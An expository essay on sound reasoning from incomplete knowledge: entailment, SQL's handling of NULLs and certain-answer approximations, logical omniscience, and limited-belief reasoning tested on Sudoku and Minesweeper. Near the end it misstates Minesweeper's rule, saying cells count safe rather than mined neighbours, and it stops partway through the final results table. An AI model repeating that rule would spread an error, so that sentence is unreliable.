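# Whether logical reasoning stays sound on fragmentary knowledge, and the algorithms that could ground it

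## What soundness means when knowledge is incomplete

Deductive logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Mathematicians rely on it for proofs, and since the 1960s computer scientists have used it in programs that store statements about the world and derive new ones from them. Its central guarantee is that valid steps never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This is usually not enough for real reasoners, human or machine, because they have few premises, some of which are wrong or contradict others, and no time to derive everything that follows. Philosophers, database theorists and AI researchers have each studied part of the question of how reliable logic remains when knowledge is fragmentary.

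### One small knowledge base

A set of premises entails a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which all the premises are true. Logicians call an argument valid when its premises entail its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: if we charge high fees for university, only the rich will enrol; we charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The argument is valid whether or not either premise is true, so someone who thinks the first premise is nonsense can accept that the argument is valid and still reject the conclusion. Showing that an argument is invalid requires a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

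In AI, a knowledge base is the set of statements that a reasoner has stored and reasons from. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, the knowledge base holds only the statement that Ann is at the museum or at the concert. A stands for "Ann is at the museum" and B for "Ann is at the concert". Both can be true, since the concert may be in the museum. There are four situations to consider.

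| A | B | Possible given {A or B}? | Possible given {A or B, not A}? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | no |
| true | false | yes | no |
| false | true | yes | yes |
| false | false | no | no |

When the knowledge base contains only "A or B", three situations remain possible. A is true in two of them and false in the third, so the knowledge base entails neither A nor its negation. A knowledge base that leaves a statement undecided in this way is incomplete. This one still carries information because it excludes the last row. If someone reliable then reports that Ann is not at the museum, only the third row remains. B is true in that row, so the enlarged knowledge base entails that Ann is at the concert.

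A further report that Ann is not at the concert either would eliminate the last remaining row. A set of statements is consistent when at least one situation makes all of them true, so this set would become inconsistent. By the definition of entailment, the premises would then entail every statement, even an unrelated one such as "Ann is on the moon", because no situation would remain in which a conclusion could fail.

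Adding a statement can rule out rows but never bring one back. Let M(K) be the set of situations in which everything in K is true. K entails C exactly when M(K) lies inside M(C). If K entails C, adding new premises N leaves only the situations that M(K) and M(N) share, which all lie inside M(K) and therefore inside M(C). So entailment is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove an earlier conclusion. The Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics' *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) attributes this property to most logical systems.

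New premises can remove ignorance. "The knowledge base leaves A undecided" was true before the first report and false after it, but that statement is about the knowledge base, while A is about Ann. In *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases*, Levesque argued that questioning an incomplete knowledge base requires a language that can refer to both the subject matter and the state of the knowledge base itself.

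### Why missing facts cannot spoil a valid argument

The conclusion holds in every situation in which all the premises are true, so if they are true in the actual situation, the conclusion is too. Missing facts only leave extra rows in the table that a better-informed reasoner would have struck out. They don't remove the row that describes the real world. An unknown fact could make the conclusion false only by making one of the premises false.

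The guarantee covers only deductive arguments. If all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, then Smoothy is probably white, but learning one missing fact about Smoothy can overturn that conclusion. The argument is not valid, because both premises could be true even if Smoothy were black.

Missing knowledge usually leaves a reasoner unable to answer some questions, but sometimes the answer doesn't depend on the missing fact. Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, described three blocks in a row. The left one is green, the right one is blue, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. Is there a green block next to a block that is not green? If the middle block is green, it sits next to the blue one. If it is not green, the left block sits next to it. The answer is yes either way, although we don't know which pair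 of blocks makes it so. Similarly, a physician doesn't need to decide between two possible diagnoses that call for the same treatment.

The University of Toronto Magazine printed a version of this puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, as with the blocks, because it holds both if Anne is married and if she is not. More than 80 per cent of people answer wrongly. "Cannot tell" is a tempting answer because Anne's marital status is missing.

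Moore concluded more generally that most features of logic serve to describe situations that one knows only in part. "Or" lets a speaker assert that at least one of two statements is true without knowing which, and "some" lets a speaker assert that at least one object has a property without knowing which object. Negation lets a speaker distinguish knowing that a statement is false from not knowing that it is true. If the description had included the colour of the middle block, one could have read the answer off it without reasoning. Moore's conclusion seems right, and it reverses the common worry about using logic on incomplete knowledge, because a reasoner with a full description of the world would have little use for logic.

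Entailment is a relation between statements, and a reasoner needs a method for determining when it holds. An inference method is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it derives everything they entail. A program that only checks whether a statement is stored is sound but very incomplete. If it stores "A or B" and "not A", it can't derive B. A program that answers yes to every question is complete but useless, because it also accepts statements the premises don't entail. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", has proof systems that are both sound and complete, though completeness doesn't limit how long a proof may be.

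Both "complete" and "sound" are ambiguous here. A complete method can work on an incomplete knowledge base. For example, a perfect theorem prover given only "A or B" should return neither A nor its negation, because neither follows. Philosophers often call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Soundness of a method is a weaker property because it doesn't require true premises.

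### Where the errors come from

If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion is true. So a false conclusion means that a step was invalid or a premise was false, possibly one the reasoner never stated. Fragmentary knowledge encourages such mistakes in four ways.

One way to reason wrongly from incomplete knowledge is to assume that whatever is not known to be true is false. A chess player who has never heard of castling knows that the king moves to adjoining squares, and concludes that it can never move two squares in a single move. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook. What the player had learned is correct, since *The F.I.D.E. Laws of Chess* let the king move to any adjoining square that is not under attack. But the conclusion also depends on the false premise that the king has no other moves.

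Treating missing information as false is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a travel agent who searches a database for direct flights from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none and tells the client there are none. The answer is only as reliable as the agent's unstated assumption that the database lists every flight. Computer scientists use the term closed-world assumption for the general rule that any statement one cannot derive from the knowledge base counts as false.

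A reasoner may also run out of computation. Suppose a shopper has twenty coupons and the rules for combining them, which is all the information needed to find the cheapest basket. After trying five combinations, the shopper concludes that none brings the bill under fifty pounds, though an untried one would. This conclusion is unsound because failing to find such a combination in five attempts does not show that none exists. The shopper could still have stopped there and soundly answered "I don't know".

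Even small problems can require a hopeless amount of computation. Moore recalled the experiments of the late 1960s with resolution, a general-purpose method of theorem proving, in which the search space grew exponentially or worse with the number of formulas in the problem. Part of the trouble was poor control of the search. For example, suppose a program has the rule that X is less than Y if X + 1 is less than Y. If it works backwards from the question whether 5 is less than 3, it will check whether 6 is less than 3, then 7, then 8, and never stop. If it works forwards from known facts, it can draw only as many conclusions from rules of this form as the starting fact allows. Moore took this as a reason to keep the logic and improve the control of deduction. Better control has limits, however, because the shortest proof of an interesting arithmetical statement may have more steps than there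 are protons in the visible universe. No physical reasoner therefore fits the idealisation of logical omniscience, in which an agent believes everything its beliefs entail.

When a conclusion depends on several premises that are each usually true, the risk of error grows with each premise. Suppose a commuter's route has six connections, each of which works on 95 days out of 100. Someone who treats all six as certain will promise to be at work by nine and, if the delays are unrelated, will break the promise on about one day in four. The reasoning is valid, since the conclusion is true whenever all six premises are, but all six are true together less often than any one of them is. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) noted in *Logic and Reasoning* that a person who keeps accepting what follows from fairly probable beliefs can end up believing something quite improbable.

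Finally, a reasoner may combine fragments that conflict. According to one message, Grandmother's bus reaches the central station at six. According to a later one, she is on a different bus, which reaches the airport at seven. Someone who combines the time from one message with the place from the other will expect a bus that neither message describes. Such conflicts can be hard to spot. Any two of the three statements about Ann ("museum or concert", "not the museum", "not the concert") are consistent, so checking them in pairs reveals no conflict, even though at least one of the three must be false. Classical logic allows any conclusion to be derived from inconsistent information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of non-monotonic logic, so a sound method gives no protection against false conclusions when its premises contradict each other.

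### What follows and what to believe

Suppose a householder reads the electricity meter, multiplies by the tariff and gets a bill of £90,000 for the month. The arithmetic is correct, so the figure follows from the reading, but nobody would accept it. The householder would check the meter again.

Harman built a general argument on cases of this kind, first in the 1984 paper and then in the book *Change in View* (1986). Logic is about which statements follow from which. Reasoning, as Harman uses the word, is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and in it "there is subtracting as well as adding". For example, modus ponens says that q always follows from "p" and "if p then q", but someone who believes both premises shouldn't always come to believe q. If q is absurd, it may be better to give up p or the conditional. If q is trivial, there may be no point in using limited memory to store it.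 "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly" follows from "I am wearing blue socks", but is hardly worth remembering. Harman also makes exceptions to the advice to avoid inconsistency. When someone lacks the time or ability to resolve a clever paradox, the sensible course is to live with the contradiction and keep it fairly isolated.

Entailment can be monotonic even though a sensible person's beliefs are not. Suppose a friend calls from the concert hall to say that Ann is not there. Under classical logic, the enlarged set of statements still entails that she is at the concert, but now also entails that she is not. It follows that at least one of the three statements is false. Which one to drop depends on how much one trusts each informant, which is not part of the proof.

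Some philosophers think that Harman made the gap too wide, and they look for a bridge principle, a general rule that links what follows to what one should believe. The crudest version says that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail. It fails in the electricity bill example, and John Broome pointed out that because every statement entails itself, the rule would also oblige people to believe whatever they already believe, even if they formed the belief carelessly. John MacFarlane distinguished eighteen alternatives by whether the rule states an obligation, a permission or only a reason, whether it demands belief or only forbids disbelief, and how much of the conditional the "ought" governs.

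A more promising rule in this family forbids believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion. The householder can comply by rejecting the meter reading. If the rule covers only entailments the person knows about, astronomically long proofs also stop being a problem.

The preface paradox is harder to resolve. An author has researched every claim in a long book and believes each one, but also believes that at least one is wrong, because long books generally contain errors. The author therefore believes every claim but disbelieves their conjunction, even though it obviously follows from them, and there is no particular claim that it would be reasonable to withdraw. One solution is to weaken the rule from a strict obligation to a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Steinberger maintains in *Consequence and Normative Guidance* that Harman's challenge can be met. Harman's own position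 leaves some room for a link between implication and belief, since a principle in *Change in View* allows that the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply something can be a reason to believe it.

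## Answering queries from records with missing values

A database with gaps is one of the simplest kinds of incomplete knowledge base. Gaps appear when, for example, a clerk records a payment without its order number or a sensor fails for an hour. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, marks them with the word NULL. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of NULL, including marking attributes that don't apply and data known to be dirty. Most of the theory covers only values that exist but are missing from the database.

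### Certain answers

On that reading, a database with gaps stands for a set of complete databases, one for each way of filling in the gaps. These complete databases correspond to the rows that remained possible in the table about Ann. A certain answer is one that the query returns on every database in this set. Let D be the database, Q the query, and v any assignment of values to the nulls, so that v(D) is D with its gaps filled in. An answer a without nulls is certain if a belongs to Q(v(D)) for every v. *Certain Answers as Objects and Knowledge* (Libkin, 2014) traces the formal definition to 1979. Most of the work described here also assumes that no rows are missing, which is the closed-world assumption applied to rows.

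*Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* (Guagliardo and Libkin, 2017) uses a small bookshop as an example. One table lists three orders, Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3, and another lists two customers, John (Cust1) and Mary (Cust2). A payments table has two rows: Cust1 paid for Ord1, and Cust2 paid for Ord2. The example then replaces the order number in Mary's payment with NULL.

| Query | SQL, complete data | SQL, with the NULL | Certain answers, with the NULL |
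|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders are unpaid? | Ord3 | none | none |
| Which customers have no paid order? | none | Cust2 | none |
| Which customers paid for Ord2 or for something other than Ord2? | Cust1, Cust2 | Cust1 | Cust1, Cust2 |

SQL returns Mary for the query about customers with no paid order, although the data don't guarantee that she belongs in the result. If the missing entry is any of the three listed orders, she has a paid order. She belongs in the result only if her payment was for an order that isn't in the orders table. In the last query, SQL makes the opposite mistake and omits Mary, who is a certain answer because whatever she paid for either was Ord2 or wasn't.

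The empty list of unpaid orders is correct but easy to misread. If Mary paid for Ord2, Ord3 is unpaid, and if she paid for Ord3, Ord2 is unpaid, so no particular order is unpaid in every case. But two payments cover at most two of the three orders, so at least one order is certainly unpaid. A list of certain answers cannot express "Ord2 or Ord3 is unpaid". This is one reason to allow logical statements as answers, as well as rows, as Libkin proposed in 2014.

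### How SQL produces both errors

SQL evaluates conditions with three truth values: true, false and unknown. Any comparison that involves NULL is unknown, even NULL = NULL. SQL combines these values using the rules of Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic.

| A | B | A and B | A or B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
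| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Each of these rules is sensible on its own. For example, "true or unknown" is true because the unknown part can't change the result. SQL then keeps only the rows for which the whole condition is true.

SQL misses the answer because it evaluates the two halves of the condition separately. For Mary's payment, "order number = Ord2" is unknown and "order number ≠ Ord2" is unknown, so their disjunction is unknown and SQL drops the row. Seeing that the condition holds either way requires reasoning by cases, as in the puzzle of the three blocks. A truth table can't do this because its only inputs are the two unknown truth values, which don't show that the halves are opposites.

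To find customers with no paid order, SQL runs a subquery for each customer, which searches for a payment by that customer and an order with the same number. SQL keeps the customer if the subquery finds nothing. For Mary, the comparisons of NULL with Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3 are all unknown, so the subquery drops all three combinations and returns an empty result. NOT EXISTS is true of an empty result, so the outer query returns Cust2, the invented answer. Libkin (2015), in *SQL's Three-Valued Logic and Certain Answers*, traced this error to SQL's mixture of two logics. SQL uses three truth values inside the condition but converts unknown to false when it returns the rows of a subquery, which does no harm until a negation turns the false into true.

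Whether this happens depends on how the programmer writes the negation. The query for unpaid orders uses NOT IN, which keeps unknown results unknown and so tends to return too few rows. Aref and colleagues give three standard ways to ask for the rows of table R that are not in table S, all equivalent when there are no nulls. If R contains 1 and NULL, and S contains only NULL, then NOT IN returns nothing, NOT EXISTS returns both rows of R, and EXCEPT returns only the 1.

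Nulls can also make reasoning about the queries themselves invalid. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (2026) gives an example from genealogy. One query finds parent–child pairs in which the child is also a parent. Another finds parent–child pairs in which the parent has a child, possibly the same one. On complete data, the second query returns everything the first does. Suppose, however, that Alice's parent is NULL and Alice is Bob's parent. The first query returns the pair (NULL, Alice). The second doesn't, because it must match Alice's unknown parent with itself, and NULL = NULL evaluates to unknown. A program that simplifies queries using rules proved for complete data could therefore change their answers.

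The third truth value, which critics often blame, isn't essential. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) reproduces the behaviour of NOT IN in ordinary two-valued logic by adding explicit checks for NULL. Aref and colleagues report that two-valued and three-valued evaluation agree on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS. They would drop nulls from query languages and, for example, split each table into smaller ones in which a missing value is an absent row. This would make queries easier to understand, but it wouldn't remove the error in the bookshop. Mary's payment would have no row giving its order number, so a search for a paid order would find none, and the query would still return Cust2 because it treats failure to find a matching order as proof that there is none.

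### Why exact answers are expensive

The direct way to find certain answers is to fill in the gaps in every possible way, run the query on each completed database, and keep the answers that appear every time. Finitely many values suffice even when infinitely many are possible, because values that appear in neither the database nor the query are interchangeable. But 20 gaps with 100 candidate values each still give 10⁴⁰ complete databases.

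For queries with negation, no shortcut works in general. To show that an answer is not certain, it is enough to find one way of filling the gaps that makes the answer fail, which a program can check quickly. Problems where a "no" has a short, easily checked proof like this form the class coNP. Finding certain answers is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in the class. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in coNP have no efficient algorithm.

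The lecture slides *Incomplete Information* (2018) prove this using graph colouring. The problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each line becomes a row of two nulls, one for each end, and each point has the same null wherever it recurs. (SQL can't mark two nulls as the same, but the theory allows it.) Filling in the nulls then amounts to colouring the points. The query is whether the table contains four different values or a row whose two entries are equal. A proper colouring with three colours makes the answer "no", so "yes" is a certain answer exactly when no such colouring exists. A method that always computed certain answers quickly would therefore also solve the colouring problem quickly.

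SQL evaluates queries in the same core language very efficiently, within a complexity class called AC⁰ that is provably too weak to compute certain answers in general. Guagliardo and Libkin conclude that SQL must sometimes miss a certain answer or return an answer that isn't certain, though not necessarily both.

Queries are much easier to answer when they contain no negation, that is, no NOT, no difference between tables and no "not equal". It is enough to treat each null as a new value, different from all the others, and run the query as usual. Any match depends only on particular entries being equal, and they remain equal however the gaps are filled. Conversely, using new and different values is one way to fill the gaps, so every certain answer must also appear in the result. Under the closed-world assumption, the method also works for some queries with "all", such as finding the employees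 who work on every project listed in a table. SQL's own rules never return false answers to queries without negation, though they can miss some correct ones.

If whole rows may also be missing, answering queries with negation goes from requiring a lot of computation to being impossible in general. An empty database could then stand for any finite database, so a yes-or-no query has the certain answer "yes" on it only if the query is true of every finite database, and no algorithm can decide that for all queries.

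### Bounding the answers from below and above

Since computing exact answers takes too long, Libkin looked for a method that may miss some certain answers but never returns an answer that isn't certain. The 2015 version first corrects the test for whether a row is in a table. Suppose a table contains only the row (1, NULL). SQL treats the statement that (1, 1) is in the table as false, although the missing value could be 1. In the corrected version, the statement is true if the row is stored, false if the row matches nothing in the table, and unknown otherwise. Two rows match if filling in their nulls can make them equal.

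To run this on a database, Libkin translated each query into a pair, one for rows that are certainly answers and one for rows that are certainly not. The second query was unworkable because it had to list every combination of known values that matches nothing in a table. A table with 1,000 rows and three columns can contain 3,000 different values, which gives 27 billion combinations. When Guagliardo and Libkin tried the translation, some queries ran out of memory on databases with fewer than 1,000 rows.

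The replacement also uses a pair of queries. Q⁺ returns only answers that are certain, and Q? covers everything that could be an answer. A program builds both from the original query, piece by piece.

| Part of the query | In Q⁺ | In Q? |
|---|---|---|
| a stored table R | R | R |
| Q1 or Q2 | Q1⁺ or Q2⁺ | Q1? or Q2? |
| rows where A = c | A is known and equals c | A equals c or is NULL |
| rows where A ≠ c | A is known and differs from c | A differs from c or is NULL |
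| Q1 − Q2 | rows of Q1⁺ that match no row of Q2? | rows of Q1? that are not in Q2⁺ |

The last line matters most. A row is certainly in Q1 − Q2 if it is certainly an answer to Q1 and could not possibly be an answer to Q2. To be safe, the program must therefore use too small a set for Q1 and too large a set for Q2. For Q? it does the reverse, starting with everything that could be in Q1 and removing only what is certainly in Q2. Guagliardo and Libkin proved that for every database D and every way v of filling in its nulls,

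v(Q⁺(D)) ⊆ Q(v(D)) ⊆ v(Q?(D)).

So the true result always lies between the two, whatever the missing values are.

In the bookshop, the customers with no paid order are all customers (Q1) minus those with a paid order (Q2). Q1⁺ contains Cust1 and Cust2. In Q2?, the condition that the order numbers are equal becomes "equal, or one of them is NULL", so Mary's payment could match any order and Q2? also contains both customers. Subtracting Q2? from Q1⁺ leaves nothing, which removes the invented answer but does not recover the missed one. In the query about Ord2 or something else, Q⁺ requires a known order number in both halves of the condition, so it still returns only Cust1. Q? returns both customers, so Mary may belong in the result.

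Q⁺ can lose certain answers that SQL finds. Suppose R contains (1, 2) and (2, x), S contains (1, 2) and (x, 2), and T contains only (1, 2), where x is the same missing value in R and S. The query asks for the rows of R that are not in both S and T. SQL returns (2, x), which is a certain answer because T contains no row that begins with 2. Q⁺ drops it because the overestimate of what S and T share includes (x, 2), which matches (2, x) when x is 2. But S and T share (x, 2) only if x is 1, and the overestimate doesn't record that condition.

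The general approach is to underestimate what you assert and overestimate what you must rule out, switching between the two at every negation. Programmers use the same idea in abstract interpretation, a family of methods for proving that software is free of certain errors. To show that a program never divides by zero, an analyser computes a range that includes every value the divisor could take. If the range excludes zero, the division is safe. If it includes zero, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false because the range can also include values the divisor never takes. As with Q⁺, guaranteeing that one kind of error never occurs makes the method too cautious in some cases.

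*Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (2024) applies a similar idea when rows may be missing but part of the data is known to be complete. It replaces the original query with a broader one for which the database is known to contain every answer. Someone looking for a particular pupil then gets a longer list that is certain to include that pupil.

### Errors and running times in tests

The bookshop example shows that SQL can return answers the data doesn't support, but not how often this happens. Guagliardo and Libkin measured the frequency with TPC-H, a benchmark that models a business with customers, orders and suppliers. Few TPC-H queries contain NOT EXISTS, so they added textbook queries adapted to the same tables. They then randomly replaced values with NULL in the columns that allow NULLs, at rates from 0.5% to 10%. For each rate, they generated 100 databases and ran every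 query five times on each.

Every query the researchers tested returned false answers, even at a null rate of 0.5%. For some queries, nearly all the answers were false. Finding certain answers takes so much computation that the researchers used databases about a thousand times smaller than the benchmark's smallest and wrote a special program for each query to detect false answers. These programs caught only some of the errors, so the figures are lower bounds. The researchers had chosen queries with negation, so the results don't show how common false answers are across all SQL queries.

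They timed the repaired queries on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes with null rates of 1% to 5%. The results fell into three groups:

- For half of the queries, the largest group, the repair added between 1% and 4% to the running time.
- Some queries became more than a thousand times faster. Almost all of their original answers were false, and the repaired version could quickly establish that the correct result was empty.
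- The rest ran at about half their original speed on 1 gigabyte and about a quarter on 10 gigabytes. The repair adds many conditions of the form "or is NULL", which database systems handle badly when a query combines several large tables.

The theorem guarantees that precision, the share of returned answers that are certain, is 100%. Recall was also 100% on the test queries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The recall measure is also generous, because it is the share of certain answers found by SQL that the repaired query also returns, and so ignores any that SQL misses. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) reports a later comparison in which precision stayed at 100% but recall fell quickly as the amount of missing data grew. A user whose data has many gaps may therefore get reliable answers but too few to be useful.

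### Totals, averages and probabilities

Certain answers work badly for arithmetic. If a column contains the number 1 and a missing number, infinitely many totals are possible and none is certain. Toussaint, Guagliardo and Libkin (2020) found in *Knowledge-Preserving Certain Answers for SQL-like Queries* that over 90% of the TPC-H queries compute new values, so this limitation is serious. Guagliardo and Libkin had avoided the problem in their tests by dropping totals from the output and treating those inside subqueries as fixed numbers. Toussaint and colleagues extended the definition of certain answers so that an answer can contain an expression such as x + 1, where x is the missing number.

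In *Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds*, Feng, Glavic and colleagues (2021) instead store three numbers for each uncertain value: a lower bound, a best guess and an upper bound. Each row also carries bounds on how many times it occurs. In their example, an analyst compares infection rates by size of city using unreliable data from the web. Los Angeles has a rate between 3% and 4%, and the size of Sacramento is missing. Filling the gaps with best guesses gives an average of 18% for the "city" category, with no sign that the figure is doubtful. Returning only certain answers gives no result. With bounds, the average for metropolitan areas lies between 6% and 12%, with a best guess of 8.5%. For cities it lies between 7.33% and 18%, if the category has any members. The method computes such bounds in polynomial time, even for queries that compute one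 average from another, and it can run faster by accepting wider bounds.

A range does not show which values are likely. *Querying Incomplete Numerical Data* (Console, Libkin and Peterfreund, 2022) proposes using the distribution of the missing numbers, when it is known, to calculate the probability that an answer falls within a given range. Suppose the missing number in the column above follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Then the total lies between 2.5 and 3.5 with a probability of about 68%. Computing such probabilities exactly is intractable in general, but sampling can estimate them to within a fixed error in polynomial time.

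When the distribution of the missing values is unknown, one can imagine drawing each value at random from a larger and larger pool. Console, Guagliardo and colleagues call an answer almost certainly true if its probability of being correct approaches 1 as the pool grows. For a wide class of queries, these are exactly the answers one gets by treating each null as a new value, and the probability of every other answer approaches 0. SQL sometimes returns an answer whose probability approaches 0. Suppose R and S each contain only the number 1, and T contains only NULL. SQL can then return 1 for R − (S − T), which is correct only if the missing value is 1.

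Whether an answer is "almost certainly true" depends heavily on the pool of values that could replace the missing one. In the bookshop, Cust2 is an almost certainly true answer to the query about customers with no paid order, because a missing order number drawn from a huge pool is unlikely to match one of the three listed orders. But most shops would accept payments only for orders that exist. Under that rule Mary (Cust2) must have a paid order, so the probability that Cust2 is a correct answer drops from 1 to 0.

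The reason a value is missing can also be informative. If people with very high salaries tend to leave the salary field blank, a blank is evidence of a high salary. *Databases with Missing Values that are Governed by Missingness Mechanisms* (Bertossi and Toumani, 2026) represents such reasons in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence the probabilities of which others. Given a row's observed values, the network gives a probability for each way of filling the row's gaps. One of the paper's methods answers queries on the completed databases that best fit the network's overall distribution, and finding one of these takes polynomial time. The paper takes the network as given, so a wrong account of why people leave the field blank would give wrong probabilities.

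## Sound reasoning under a computation limit

Guagliardo and Libkin's repaired queries stay fast by missing some certain answers, but never return a false one. A reasoner working with logical statements in general can do the same by taking only valid steps and stopping before it has derived everything its knowledge base entails. To describe such a reasoner, logicians had to drop an assumption of the standard theory of knowledge and find a way to measure effort.

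### Logical omniscience

The standard theory follows Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and represents an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be for all the agent knows. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. In the table about Ann, the worlds are the rows that remain possible. If statements are true in every row, anything they entail is also true in every row, so the agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs.

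This logical omniscience leaves an agent with nothing to work out. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) quotes Robert Stalnaker's complaint that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". The assumption also fails in computer security. A number's prime factors follow from the number itself, but some codes are safe only because nobody can factor a very large number in a reasonable time. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) gives attackers who cannot factor large numbers as a case that the standard theory gets wrong.

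Hintikka had mentioned that the theory could also be read as describing what follows from an agent's knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Levesque took up this reading in 1984 and distinguished implicit from explicit belief. An agent implicitly believes everything its beliefs entail, so omniscience is correct for implicit belief. Explicit belief covers only what the agent actually holds, and needs a different logic. In the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, every reader who accepts the description implicitly believes that a married person is looking at an unmarried one, but most readers don't believe it explicitly.

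Halpern and Pucella compared four ways to describe explicit belief.

| Approach | The agent knows a statement if | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic belief sets | it is on a list of what the agent knows | recording knowledge that the modeller has already established |
| Awareness | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it | agents who have never thought of some concept |
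| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm answers "yes" | agents whose method the modeller can specify |
| Impossible worlds | it is true in every world the agent considers possible, including some that break the laws of logic | agents who cannot tell that a possibility is impossible |

Suppose Alice doesn't know whether some large number is prime. Intuitively, she considers two worlds possible, one where it is prime and one where it isn't. One of them is mathematically impossible, but she can't tell which, so impossible worlds describe her state well. Algorithmic knowledge better describes an eavesdropper who can open an encrypted message only with the right key, because a few simple rules generate everything the eavesdropper can read.

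For any finite list of statements, each approach can describe an agent who knows exactly those statements, as long as the agent isn't required to consider any logically possible world. Once the agent also assigns probabilities to statements, awareness still forces logically equivalent statements to have the same probability, even if the agent can't see that they are equivalent, whereas impossible worlds allow their probabilities to differ. But a framework that fits any list of beliefs doesn't predict which beliefs a given amount of thinking will produce, so predicting them requires a particular algorithm.

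### Reasoning in levels

In 2004, Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque proposed limited belief, a way to reason soundly under a computation limit. It works on clauses, which are sets of literals joined by "or". A literal is a basic statement, such as p, or the negation of one.

At level 0 the reasoner repeats one step, unit propagation. When it knows a literal, it deletes the opposite literal from every clause. For example, if it knows "not p", it shortens "p or q" to q. It then knows q, which may let it shorten other clauses. If a clause loses all its literals, the premises contradict each other.

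Suppose the knowledge base is {p or q, p or not-q}. It entails p, but at level 0 the reasoner finds nothing, because it knows no single literal from which to start. At level 1 it may split on one unknown, which means trying each possible value in turn and keeping what holds in every branch. Here it splits on q:

- If q is true, "p or not-q" shrinks to p.
- If q is false, "p or q" shrinks to p.

Since p holds in both branches, the reasoner concludes p. The three-block puzzle also needs one split, on the colour of the middle block.

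The reasoner believes a statement at level k + 1 if it can pick an unknown and, for each possible value, would believe the statement at level k after adding that value. If a value leads to a contradiction, that case counts as supporting every statement, because it can't describe the real situation.

Every level is sound. If the premises are true, q is either true or false, so one of the two branches adds only a true statement. Propagation is valid, so everything derived in that branch is true, including any conclusion found in all branches. The same argument covers splits inside splits. Klassen and colleagues also proved, for their version, that a higher level never loses a conclusion, because an extra split only adds information to each branch and added information can't undo a propagation. With as many splits as unknowns, the reasoner in effect goes through the whole truth table, so for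 statements without "all" or "some" it eventually finds every consequence.

Some conclusions need two levels, and then the order of the splits can matter. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, give an example with four clauses that together entail h:

- f or g or h
- f or not-g or h
- not-f or j or h
- not-f or not-j or h

If the reasoner splits on f first, each branch is left with a pair of clauses like the one above. A second split, on g where f is false and on j where f is true, then yields h. If the reasoner splits on g first and then on f, it cannot derive h in the branches where f is true, because the clauses about j would need a third split.

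Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, showed that at level k, the running time for statements without "all" or "some" grows at most in proportion to 2ᵏ × nᵏ⁺², where n is the combined length of the knowledge base and the query. Each further level therefore multiplies the bound by 2n, or by 2,000 when the combined length is 1,000 symbols.

Schwering's logic also allows "all" and "some". No algorithm can decide in general whether one first-order statement entails another, but an algorithm can always decide whether the reasoner believes a statement at a given level. Individuals that a formula doesn't mention are interchangeable, so a finite number of them can stand for all the rest, as with the interchangeable values in databases with nulls. The drawback is that some consequences don't appear at any level.

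### Sudoku and Minesweeper

The case for limited belief depends on the hypothesis that one or two splits are enough for most practical problems. Schwering tested this hypothesis on two puzzle games with a program called LIMBO. Both games are computationally hard on boards of arbitrary size, though people often solve them easily. The Sudoku test used eight puzzles of each difficulty from the *New York Times* and 125 from the "Top 1465", a collection of extremely difficult puzzles. The program looked for a cell it could fill at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. Each time it filled a cell, it added the number to its knowledge base and went back to level 0. The table gives averages per puzzle.

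| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Top 1465 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells given as clues | 38.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Filled at level 0 | 42.8 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| Filled at level 1 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Filled at level 2 | – | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Filled at levels 3 to 5 | – | – | – | 3.6 |
| Time | 0.1 s | 0.8 s | 4.1 s | 49.5 min |

The program filled most cells by propagation alone, even in the hardest puzzles. Only about eight of the 63 empty cells needed two or more splits, but the average time rose from seconds to most of an hour.

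In Minesweeper, a player uncovers the safe cells of a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. Each uncovered cell shows how many of its neighbours are safe. When the program couldn't show that any cell was safe, it guessed. The table gives the share of 1,000 games that the program won on each board.

| Highest level allowed | 8×8, 10 mines | 16×16, 40 mines | 16×30, 99 mines | 32×64, 320 mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
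| 0 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 1.4% | 28.3% |
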